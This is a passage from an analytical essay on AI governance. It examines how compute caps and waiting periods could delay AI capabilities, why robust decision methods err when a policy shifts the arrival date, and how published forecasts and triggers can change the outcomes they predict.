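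The growing difficulty of finding ideas raises Cotra's estimate, but it also slows the loop, because a company needs ever more research labour just to keep up its new pace. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so the extra labour has to come from AI. If AI help grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, progress keeps accelerating, and Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One year of faster progress is also too little to show that the acceleration will compound.

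### A tenfold cut in compute

The loop makes progress less dependent on chips, but AI systems that do research still need compute, both to operate and to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a model of AI progress that includes the loop. Simulations with a modified version suggest that cutting a company's research and training compute to a tenth would make progress about six times slower than freezing it at its original level (median estimate, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8).

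The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps the models it has already trained and continues to improve its algorithms. In the modified model, effective compute *Q* builds up over time:

d*Q*/d*t* = *T* × *S*

*T* is the compute the company uses for training each year, and *S* is the efficiency of its software. When *T* falls to a tenth of its previous level, the growth of *Q* at first falls to a tenth as well. Growth then partly recovers, because the software keeps improving and makes the remaining compute more useful.

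Suppose the company ends up *N* times slower. By the time it reaches any given level of capability, it has needed 10/*N* times as much software efficiency as it would have needed with full compute, to make up for the missing chips. It has therefore used up more of the easy ideas, which slows it further. If research effort falls by a factor of *k*, and β again measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, then

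*N* = *k* × (10/*N*)^β

which gives

*N* = (*k* × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

The slowdown is *k* if β is close to zero, because ideas barely get harder to find, and approaches ten if β is very large, because better software can't make up for the missing compute. With β equal to 1, cutting research effort by a factor of 3.6 slows progress by a factor of 6.

This result looks quite different from that of Whitfill and colleagues because their model concerns how fast compute grows, while the tenfold cut concerns how much of it there is. In their model, a company that lost nine tenths of its compute and then went back to growing at the old rate would face a fixed delay, the time its compute takes to grow tenfold. At growth of 4.5 times a year, in the middle of the range they cite for frontier training compute, that would be about 18 months. In the simulations, compute stays at the lower level, so the delay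 keeps growing, and progress that would have taken six months takes three years.

A planner who wants to limit compute therefore has to decide both how much to cut and what happens after the cut. The two models largely agree on the importance of experiments. The AI Futures simulations include human and AI labour, but progress depends almost entirely on experiment compute during the fastest period, when AI researchers are plentiful and chips to test their ideas are scarce.

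### Modelled delays from specific policies

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed a pretraining run (the long first stage of training a new model) by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, estimates the effect of each step. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives.

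Larsen and Dean, also at the AI Futures Project, instead propose capping the share of compute that companies can use to improve capabilities. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research, and would publish audited figures for how they use their compute. Larsen and Dean estimate how long this would delay an intelligence explosion, a period when AI research by AI systems makes capabilities improve extremely fast.

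| Policy | Milestone | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60 day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
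| 14 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the 60 to 90 day wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. If companies had to wait only after major new models, the rule would presumably cause less delay.

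### Why some policies delay arrival more than others

The cap has the largest effect because it reduces several inputs at once and continues to reduce them. It covers training, experiments and the compute that AI researchers run on, so a company cannot escape it by moving chips between them. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company starts with 64 per cent of its compute in capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15 per cent would reduce it by a factor of slightly more than four.

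The compute-slowdown model provides a rough check on Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. If the company's total compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the capped share will match the original amount after 11 to 13 months. The company would then progress at its old pace, about a year behind schedule. This agrees well with their estimate, although their example is not data from a real company and the check leaves out the feedback from AI research. Under any percentage cap, a company that buys enough chips can return to its old pace of research without breaking the rule, unless regulators keep lowering the percentage.

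A waiting period restricts AI labour without affecting compute. The labour continues, because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind. How much the wait slows research depends on how quickly the models improve. If AI help doubles research speed every six months, working with tools that are 60 days out of date makes research about a fifth slower. If research speed doubles every two months, the same wait cuts it in half.

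This explains why the waiting period delays later milestones more than earlier ones. It slows progress most when AI research is moving quickly, and most of that fast research happens after AI systems can do the research by themselves. A longer wait would have a larger effect from the start. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If research speed doubled every six months, a nine-month wait would cut it to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

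The six-week pretraining delay slows progress the least. It happens once, and research continues during it. When the run starts, the company can use what its researchers learned in that time, and it can presumably use the idle chips for other work during the delay. Lifland estimates that the 42-day pause therefore sets progress back by only two or three days.

That figure holds only if the company catches up afterwards. If every later training run were also delayed by six weeks, and training compute accounted for 20 to 40 per cent of progress, arrival would slip by about 8 to 17 days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. One possible reason is that the standard AI Futures Model multiplies current software efficiency by all the compute a company has ever spent on training. A short pause hardly changes that total, and the model treats old compute as though the company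 had always used its new algorithms.

### How far the estimates depend on one model

All the delays in the table come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model. Gould and Bostock's results are close to Lifland's, which is mainly evidence that both ran the model correctly. If the model gives too much weight to experiment compute, for instance, both sets of results will overstate the effect of a cap and understate the effect of a waiting period. The model's figure for how strongly software progress depends on experiment compute comes from a poll of AI researchers.

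The starting date is uncertain as well. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe "huge weaknesses" in the model's original method, which used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would automate coding. Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be, and people disagree about how the trend will bend as effective compute rises. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. The date matters for policy because a cap that starts in January 2027 has less time to work if AI research is already close to full automation by then.

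Some of the conclusions depend less on the model. A cut to all research compute should delay arrival more than a short pause in one training run, because the pause leaves most of the inputs untouched. The rough check on the 15 per cent cap, which doesn't use the AI Futures Model, also gives about a year. The estimates for waiting periods have no such support, because they depend directly on how much AI contributes to research and how fast that contribution is growing. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for these quantities.

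Even a correct estimate would apply only to developers that follow the policy. If one company accepted a 15 per cent cap while a rival a few months behind did not, the rival could reach the capability first, and the capability would be delayed by a few months instead of a year.

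## What goes wrong in robust methods when the plan changes the arrival date?

Analysts using robust decision making or adaptive pathways usually test every strategy against the same set of arrival dates. If a scenario has the capability arriving in 2028, it arrives in 2028 whether the strategy is to slow development or to subsidise it. The analysis therefore leaves out the delay each policy causes, which a planner needs to take into account when choosing among policies that delay a capability.

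### The premise that futures do not depend on strategies

This way of comparing strategies comes from decision theory. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes the table behind most formal models of choice. Each row is an act, each column is a possible state of the world, and each cell holds the consequence of that act in that state. The mathematics works as intended only if the states are "probabilistically and causally independent" of the acts. The calculation doesn't check this, so the analyst has to ensure it when framing the problem.

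L. J. Savage, who also proposed the rule of smallest maximum regret, built a theory of choice on such a table. Jeffrey writes in *Savage's Omelet* that Savage's book uses only one example. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth, break it into a saucer for inspection or throw it away. The cook's choice doesn't affect whether the sixth egg is rotten, just as a plan doesn't affect the sea at Southend, so the premise holds in both cases without being stated.

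Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher at Princeton, showed in *The Logic of Decision* that choosing the option with the better result in every case can be a mistake when the choice affects which case occurs. In his example, set out in *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a country must either keep its nuclear weapons or give them up, and there will be either war or peace. Someone argues that the country should disarm because disarmament dominates armament, meaning that it gives a better result in both war and peace. But nuclear weapons may deter an attack, so the country's choice could affect whether there is a war. Jeffrey points out that the argument needs the extra premise that the probabilities of war and peace are "the same, no matter which act is performed".

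A supporter of disarmament could still reply that keeping the weapons makes accidental war more likely, and that this cancels the benefit of deterrence. Whether or not this is true, the table can't represent it, because it is a claim about how the choice affects the chance of war.

### A table that recommends the wrong strategy

The same mistake is easy to make with AI, where it tends to make going ahead with development look better than it is. Suppose a government is deciding whether to slow AI development. The figures below are invented and show losses, so lower is better.

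| Strategy | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Slow development | 70 | 20 |
| Do not slow | 60 | 10 |

Slowing adds 10 to the loss in either future, perhaps because useful products come later. Early arrival adds 50 to the loss under either strategy, because safeguards are less likely to be ready. Not slowing therefore dominates. It has no regret in either future, while slowing has a regret of 10 in both. The government does not need to know how likely early arrival is to make this choice.

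Testing more futures would not reveal the problem. For any fixed arrival date, slowing has drawbacks and no benefits, so a search like the one in the carbon tax study would find no future that overturns the result, and the result would look extremely robust.

Now suppose that early arrival has a probability of 0.8 if the government does nothing and 0.2 if it slows development. The expected losses are

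Slow development: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30

Do not slow: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50

The ranking has reversed, although the table's figures have not changed. Reading down a column compares the two strategies as if they led to the same arrival date. In practice, the government is mostly choosing between slowing with late arrival, which costs 20, and not slowing with early arrival, which costs 60.

The general condition is simple. Let *p* be the probability of early arrival without slowing and *q* the probability with it. If *D* is the extra loss from early arrival and *c* is the cost of slowing, then slowing has the lower expected loss when

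(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *c*

With these figures, slowing is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of early arrival by more than 0.2. A cut from 0.9 to 0.6 is worth as much as a cut from 0.35 to 0.05, and *p* matters only because it limits how large the cut can be. A government that knew roughly how much slowing reduces this probability could therefore have good reason to slow down, even if it were very unsure when the capability will arrive. A better forecast of the date alone might not help it much.

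Forecasts also tend to describe only one of the rows. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", some time in 2027 a company will be better off with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast is evidence about *p*. An analyst who used it for both rows would implicitly assume that a slowdown has no effect.

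Jeffrey's own theory avoids this by letting the probabilities vary with the act. In a later chapter by Jeffrey, *Decision*, the value of an option is the expected utility conditional on choosing it:

Value(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × Utility(*a*, *s*)

Here *a* is the act and the sum runs over the states *s*. Savage's theory instead uses *P*(*s*), which is the same for every act. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* notes that probabilities of states conditional on acts do not exist in Savage's framework, so an analyst working entirely within it cannot write down the fact that would change the answer.

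Conditional probabilities can mislead too, if an act is only a sign of a state and doesn't help to cause it. Jeffrey discusses a suggestion by the statistician R. A. Fisher that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. With Jeffrey's illustrative figures, a smoker who continues has a 9.3 per cent chance of cancer and one who quits has a 2.5 per cent chance, even though, on Fisher's hypothesis, quitting protects nobody. (Fisher was wrong about smoking, but the logic is sound.)

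AI policy could easily produce misleading patterns of this kind. Governments may be most willing to slow development when a dangerous capability already looks close, which would make restraint coincide with early arrival. Restraint could also coincide with late arrival, since a company whose research has stalled may have little to lose by promising a pause. The planner couldn't infer the effect of restraint from either pattern. *p* and *q* need to describe what would follow from each choice, which is harder to estimate than how often restraint has coincided with early or late arrival.

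### Mistaking an outcome for an outside condition

Robust decision making usually tests a strategy against many simulated futures. To summarise the ones in which the strategy fails, analysts often use scenario discovery, in which a computer searches the futures for a short description of the conditions that lead to failure. Helgeson calls this kind of method bottom-up because it starts from a particular policy and works back to the conditions under which that policy fails.

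Helgeson's example is Boston's water supply. The existing reservoirs are adequate if they can meet the city's full demand with at least 95 per cent reliability. They fall short if the climate becomes too warm or too dry, and a line on a chart of temperature and rainfall marks where they stop being adequate. Climate scientists then need only judge how likely the city is to end up on the wrong side of that line, and don't have to predict most details of the future climate.

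Suppose analysts use the same approach for a government that plans to fund a large computing centre and have safeguards working by the start of 2032. Without the centre, the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2029 to the start of 2041 (these figures are also invented). If the analysts treat the arrival date as an outside condition, they will find through scenario discovery that the plan fails when the capability arrives before 2032, which happens in a quarter of the futures.

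But if the centre brings arrival forward by two years, the plan fails whenever the capability would otherwise have arrived before 2034. That is five years out of twelve, or about 42 per cent of futures. "The plan fails when arrival is early" is still true, but it doesn't describe the outside world alone, because the plan helps make arrival early.

A new reservoir would let Boston cope with drier weather, which would move the line between adequate and inadequate conditions. Helgeson therefore warns that a line drawn for one policy may not suit another. Boston's problem is still simpler than the computing centre's, because the reservoir would not make the weather any drier, whereas the computing centre moves the arrival date closer to an unchanged deadline for safeguards.

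The error also affects how analysts improve the plan. Once they learn it is vulnerable to early arrival, they will probably look for ways to cope, such as finishing the safeguards sooner or training more emergency staff. They have no reason to reconsider the computing centre, because the analysis never connected it with the failure. They would be more likely to notice the connection if they had searched over conditions the government doesn't control, such as how much research the capability still requires and how strongly progress depends on compute.

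### Triggers that shorten their own warning

An adaptive plan might seem safer, since it waits for a measurement and needs no forecast of the date. It still needs a forecast of the time between the trigger and the hazard. For the Thames, that was the remaining rise in the water divided by the speed of the rise. AI time horizons have grown exponentially, so the planner counts doublings instead. If *T* is the trigger level, *H* the level at which the hazard begins and *d* the doubling time, then

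warning = *d* × log₂(*H* / *T*)

Suppose a plan has a trigger at an 8-hour time horizon and the hazard begins at 64 hours, three doublings later. The planned safeguard takes 12 months to put in place.

| Doubling time | Warning | Safeguard with a 12-month lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, the trend from 2019 to 2025 | 21 months | Ready 9 months early |
| 3.6 months, METR's estimate in November 2026 | 10.8 months | 1.2 months late |

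The plan works only if the doubling time is at least four months. Kinniment and colleagues estimate it at 3.6 months and report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, so a trigger at 8 hours would already have fired. If the two scales are comparable and the trend continues, models will reach 64 hours in about four and a half months.

Neither level is known to mark the point where AI becomes dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. The human completion times are also closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project.

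Measurement also adds some error. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which would take two months off the warning from three doublings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent under different ways of handling the human completion times. The time horizons themselves are less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. At the faster rate, the trigger could then fire more than four months too early or too late. Much of that error would cancel out, though, if the planner had set the hazard level on the same flawed scale.

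Equal multiples of task length are not always equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Most of the irregularity is between 2 and 30 minutes, so this is only a weak objection to counting doublings from 8 hours upwards. A bigger problem in that range is the lack of long tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

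Planners can deal with errors like these as London does, by leaving a wider margin. It's much harder to leave a margin for a change that the trigger causes. Suppose the doubling time is 7 months until the trigger fires and 3.6 months afterwards, perhaps because rivals take the signal to mean that a valuable capability is near. A planner who expected 21 months of warning based on the earlier trend would get only 10.8. Measuring that trend more carefully would not have helped, because the speed had not yet changed.

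How soon rivals react also matters. If progress stays at its old speed for about two and a half months after the trigger fires, the safeguard will be ready just in time. Rivals who need a year to obtain more chips may therefore do less harm to the plan than rivals who can move chips to a new project within a week.

At the faster rate, a 12-month safeguard needs a trigger at about 6.3 hours instead of 8 to be ready in time. But if the trigger itself speeds up progress, setting it earlier also starts the fast period earlier, and the hazard would arrive more than a month sooner than under the original plan. Each halving of the trigger adds 3.6 months of warning and brings the hazard forward by 3.4 months. A flood planner who builds too soon wastes money, but an AI planner who triggers too soon could also leave less time for every other preparation for the same hazard.

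A trigger can also lengthen the warning. If the planned action slows AI development enough to raise the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, the warning grows to 21.6 months and the safeguard is ready with time to spare. In both cases, the outcome depends on the speed of progress after the trigger fires, which planners cannot infer from the earlier trend.

### How existing applications to AI treat arrival

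A few people have applied these methods to AI, and they treat the arrival date in different ways. Max Reddel's series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* introduces the methods to AI governance researchers. It proposes an agent-based model of governments, companies and other parties, and a search for policies that do well across tens of thousands of scenarios. Such a model could, in principle, calculate the arrival date from what companies and governments do.

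Reddel's illustrative scenarios don't take full advantage of this. In the worst case, superintelligent AI develops quickly without effective safeguards or regulation, and in the best case, international cooperation leads to strict regulation and careful development. A policymaker might want to choose regulation, but here it is already part of the future in which that choice is tested. The series is a research proposal, so a finished model might well separate the policy choice from the future.

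Sarma and colleagues are more explicit about the assumption. Their analysis largely assumes that the current course of investment and improvement will continue, though perhaps at a different rate. They name regulation among the things that could interrupt it, so they accept that policy can affect arrival. But in preferring policies that are useful at any arrival date, they judge how a policy performs given a date and leave out its effect on that date.

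How much this matters depends on the policy. The paper sets out the common argument that it is better to plan around early arrival, because being unprepared in the early 2030s could be disastrous, while preparing too soon mainly means having evaluators and technical staff before they are needed. It also gives counterarguments, including the harm from regulation that comes too early or works badly. The comparison between preparing too late and too soon has the same form as the two-by-two table above, but it is much safer to rely on, because hiring evaluators probably has little effect on when a capability arrives. The paper's support for computing infrastructure is harder to defend this way, because infrastructure is more likely to affect the arrival date.

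Sarma and colleagues want their triggers to prompt a reassessment, not an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and other striking thresholds without any dramatic change in policy, and people often dispute a threshold's significance when a system crosses it. Reassessing first avoids committing to the wrong response, but it takes up part of the lead time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, three doublings give 10.8 months of warning, and a government that takes 3.6 months to decide what a signal means has used up a third of it.

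In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of what a government must be able to do when an AI crisis happens. They build a library of 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They vary the scenarios systematically along yes-or-no dimensions to avoid picking only the most obvious ones. They then rate each government capability in each scenario on whether it would help, whether the government could improvise it in time and whether anything else could replace it.

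The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings of each, so its results are tentative. Setting up a clear chain of responsibility and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under nearly every ranking method. All but one of the 13 capabilities would usually need advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government that had prepared most of them might still fail.

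One of the yes-or-no dimensions in this library is whether AI has begun to improve itself, which is treated as part of the scenario and never as a result of government action. That is mostly reasonable for a plan about responding to crises. The paper doesn't say when a government should invest in a capability that it may need only later, and it calls this omission "a deliberate non-goal, and a real limit". It therefore makes no lead-time calculation that a faster arrival could invalidate.

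The method has more trouble with prevention. It ranks a capability by the share of scenarios in which it would help, and gives every scenario equal weight. Suppose a government's power to inspect data centres deterred half of the crises in the library. This would not raise the power's ranking, because all the scenarios would remain in the library with the same weights. Mengesha and colleagues accept that equal weighting is a choice and not a neutral position. They defend it on the grounds that other weights would require predictions, but equal weighting is also a prediction that the government's preparations will not make any crisis more or less likely.

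### When treating arrival as given does no harm

The assumption is harmless for many planners. A small country that trains no advanced models and hosts few data centres can treat *p* and *q* as equal when it decides how much protective equipment to buy for its hospitals, or who should take charge in a cyberattack. It can use robust decision making as a flood planner would.

Large countries can often treat the arrival date as unaffected by their choice too, provided they ask a narrow enough question. The United States has considerable influence on AI progress, but its choice between two ways of training hospital staff doesn't affect that progress. Even a policy that does affect arrival need not complicate a comparison if every option includes it. For instance, a government already committed to a computing centre can use the same arrival dates to compare emergency plans, as long as those dates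 take the centre into account.

Small effects are harder to dismiss when the stakes are very high. If a country's policy changes the probability of early arrival by only one in a thousand, that effect still outweighs the policy's cost when the harm from early arrival would be more than a thousand times that cost. A small country might reasonably ignore the effect if it counts only the harm to its own citizens, but counting the harm to everyone could change that conclusion.

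A country's size is also a poor guide to its influence on the arrival date. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a government can cut off computing power more easily if the computers are on its own territory. A small state with cheap electricity and several large data centres may therefore have more influence than a much larger one without them. Its emergency planners can still take the arrival date as given when they buy hospital equipment, but its energy ministry cannot when it decides whether to approve another data centre.

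## Can a forecast or an announced trigger change the arrival?

A published forecast can make a dangerous capability arrive earlier or later, because investors, developers and officials may read it and change their plans. Social scientists call this reflexivity. An announced trigger can have the same effect, because developers know in advance what will happen when a capability reaches a certain level.

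Reflexivity can make a forecast less accurate or more accurate. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. A traffic service that reports an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. A video site that predicts a viewer will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the viewer more likely to watch it. AI forecasts could have either effect. Sarma and colleagues suggest that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI, which may speed up development, but they also note that a forecast can provoke regulation.

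### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction in advance. Also in 1954, Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts.

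Let *F* be the published forecast and *g*(*F*) the outcome that follows once people have reacted to it. This *g* is a response function with a forecast, instead of a strategy, as its input. The forecast comes true if

*F* = *g*(*F*)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. At least one exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and *g* is continuous, meaning a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

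A graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the arrival on the vertical axis shows why. The two are equal along the diagonal. If a capability must arrive between 0 and 72 months from now, the line for *g* starts on or above the diagonal, because arrival cannot come before month 0, and ends on or below it, because arrival cannot come after month 72. If the line is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point is accurate even after everyone has read it.

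People's reactions can affect a forecast in very different ways. In one invented case, short forecasts attract investment, so *g*(*F*) = 12 + 0.5*F*. In another, they prompt caution, so *g*(*F*) = 36 − 0.5*F*.

| Published forecast | Arrival if short forecasts attract investment | Arrival if short forecasts prompt caution |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
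| 36 months | 30 months | 18 months |

In both cases, the only accurate forecast is 24 months. A forecast of 12 months is wrong by 6 months in the first case and by 18 in the second. If β is the slope of *g*, the error is (1 − β) × (24 − *F*), so a positive slope shrinks the error and a negative slope enlarges it. Forecasters whose early dates attract investment will therefore have better track records than forecasters whose early dates prompt caution, even if both groups understand the technology equally well.

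A forecaster has to know *g* to find the fixed point, and Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose that in the first case half of the investors ignore the forecast and keep expecting arrival in 48 months. The response becomes 24 + 0.25*F*, and the accurate forecast moves from 24 months to 32. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

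A trigger can also break the continuity that the result depends on. Suppose a government promises strict controls on AI development if the leading forecast falls below 24 months. The capability would arrive in 36 months with the controls and in 18 without them. A forecast below 24 months is then wrong because it triggers the controls, and any other forecast is wrong because it doesn't, so no single date can be forecast correctly. This is one reason to tie a trigger to a measured capability instead of a forecast, although developers can react to that kind of trigger too.

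### Learning from past errors

Companies that use machine learning face a version of this problem whenever their predictions affect the data they collect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem mathematically and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A prediction model is performatively stable if it still looks best on the data that its own use produces. Companies usually cope by retraining the model on new data, which eventually produces a stable model if, roughly, the predictions do not affect the data too strongly.

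The arrival example behaves the same way if the forecaster uses each outcome as the next forecast. When short forecasts attract investment, the forecasts run 12, 18, 21, 22.5 months and so on towards 24. When they prompt caution, the forecasts run 12, 30, 21, 25.5, alternating around 24 but getting closer. Hardt (2026) proves the general rule in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. The distance from the fixed point is multiplied by the slope β each time, so it shrinks only if β lies between −1 and 1. With a slope of 1.5 and the same fixed point, a forecast of 20 months would lead to earlier and earlier forecasts of 18, 15 and 10.5.

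Hardt also shows that a forecaster can work out β from two rounds of revision. For example, if successive forecasts are 12, 18 and 21 months, the revisions are 6 and 3 months, so β is 0.5. The forecaster can then calculate the fixed point directly, without waiting for the errors to shrink. But this works only if nothing else changes between rounds, and in AI the supply of chips, the algorithms and the money available all change between forecasts.

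A more basic difficulty is that a capability arrives only once. Before then, forecasters can revise their dates in response to benchmark scores and spending plans, but they can't learn from the outcome. The convergence results are more useful for quantities that people forecast repeatedly, such as next year's longest time horizon.

### Accuracy as a goal

When a forecast affects the outcome, several different forecasts may each be accurate. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how they assume readers respond, a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would be correct if published. The newspaper could defend any of the three as accurate, but the bank would much prefer the 10 per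 cent forecast.

AI investment could have a similar structure if investors mainly follow one another. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and those who do the opposite "hermits". If nearly everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can come true even when nobody could have correctly predicted the outcome in private. If investors believed a forecast of arrival in 2028, they might invest enough to make it correct, but a forecast of 2035 would also have been correct if they had believed that instead.

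Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't solve this, and it can reward them for exaggerating. Suppose the chance that a capability arrives by some deadline is 20 per cent plus 0.6 times the published probability. The honest forecast is then 50 per cent, the only one that equals the chance it produces. Under the Brier score, a common measure that penalises squared error, its expected penalty is 0.25. A forecaster who publishes 100 per cent raises the true chance to 80 per cent, which makes the outcome easier to predict and lowers the expected penalty to 0.2.

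Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast can affect the outcome, under mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches what the forecaster believes will happen after publishing it. Errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common in their simulations. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as they like, provided the forecast's influence is limited. No such rules exist for questions with three or more outcomes. It is therefore easier to reward an honest forecast of whether a capability will arrive by the end of 2027 than an honest set of probabilities for each year.

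*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always match outcomes on average by choosing at random among several forecasts, even when the response jumps. In the example of the government that acts when the forecast is below 24 months, a forecaster could publish 24 months two thirds of the time and a date just below it one third of the time. Arrival would average 24 months over many repetitions, but each forecast would be wrong by 6 or 12 months. The paper also shows that predictions can match outcomes perfectly on average and explain none of the variation in them. Such a forecast would be little help to a planner who has to prepare for one particular arrival.

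### Moore's law as a forecast and a plan

Moore's law is the best-known case of a technology forecast that may have fulfilled itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Sarma and colleagues report that Moore later called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

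The strongest evidence comes from the chip industry's own schedules. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, describes how SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, set out in the early 1990s to introduce new generations of manufacturing technology every two years instead of every three. Chipmakers and their suppliers drew up roadmaps that listed the technologies each generation needed, when they had to be ready and which were holding up the rest. The 1994 roadmap still assumed three-year intervals, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap adopted the two-year interval. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 40 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and about 62 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999.

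Flamm, who helped shape American policy towards the consortium as an official, also credits growing competition. The two causes are hard to separate, since the companies that shared a roadmap were also trying to beat each other to market. Later calls to return to a slower pace failed because no company wanted to slow down while its rivals were likely to continue.

The accuracy of Moore's law is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction that is repeatedly revised to fit the facts will look accurate. Mollick (2006) shows that Moore and others revised the law as the industry changed. By 1975 the prediction was a doubling every two years, and many later accounts give 18 months. Writers also still disagree about what caused the pace of improvement. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, some think the pace was inherent in the technology, while others compare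 the law to legislation that the leading companies agreed to keep in force because it helped them coordinate.

The roadmaps support the fairly narrow conclusion that a shared schedule can speed up a technology when it gives many companies compatible deadlines and directs research to whatever is causing delay. The industry beat its 1994 forecast and then wrote the faster pace into the next one, so its forecasts followed the pace of progress at least as much as they drove it. AI forecasts could have a similar effect if chipmakers, power companies and developers built their plans around them, but a date published by a research group doesn't give anyone a task or a deadline.

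### Whether AI timelines move money or policy

Sarma and colleagues state that optimistic forecasts drive funding, but they don't measure how much funding changes when forecasts change. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the influence often runs the other way, and that AI companies' changing timelines reflect funding cycles and the need to look like leaders. A company seeking funding has a reason to say that its product is close.

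If both are right, forecasts and investment will rise together, and we can't tell from that pattern alone how much each contributes. A better test would be to measure investment after a forecast changed for a reason unrelated to money, such as someone finding an error in a widely used model.

Events in November 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether a forecast influenced a developer. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier and called for an industry-wide pause or substantial pacing. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive proposed waiting periods for new models, and the company adopted a short one. The earlier forecast dates may have prompted this caution. But the forecasters said their main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which used data Anthropic had supplied, so the same evidence could have persuaded both groups.

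People can also react to a different date from the one forecasters expect. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe superhuman AI arriving in 2027 in their detailed scenario, *AI 2027*. In November 2025, they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. In the response function, *F* is the forecast as readers understand it, and many readers may have taken it from the title.

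### How to read a conditional forecast

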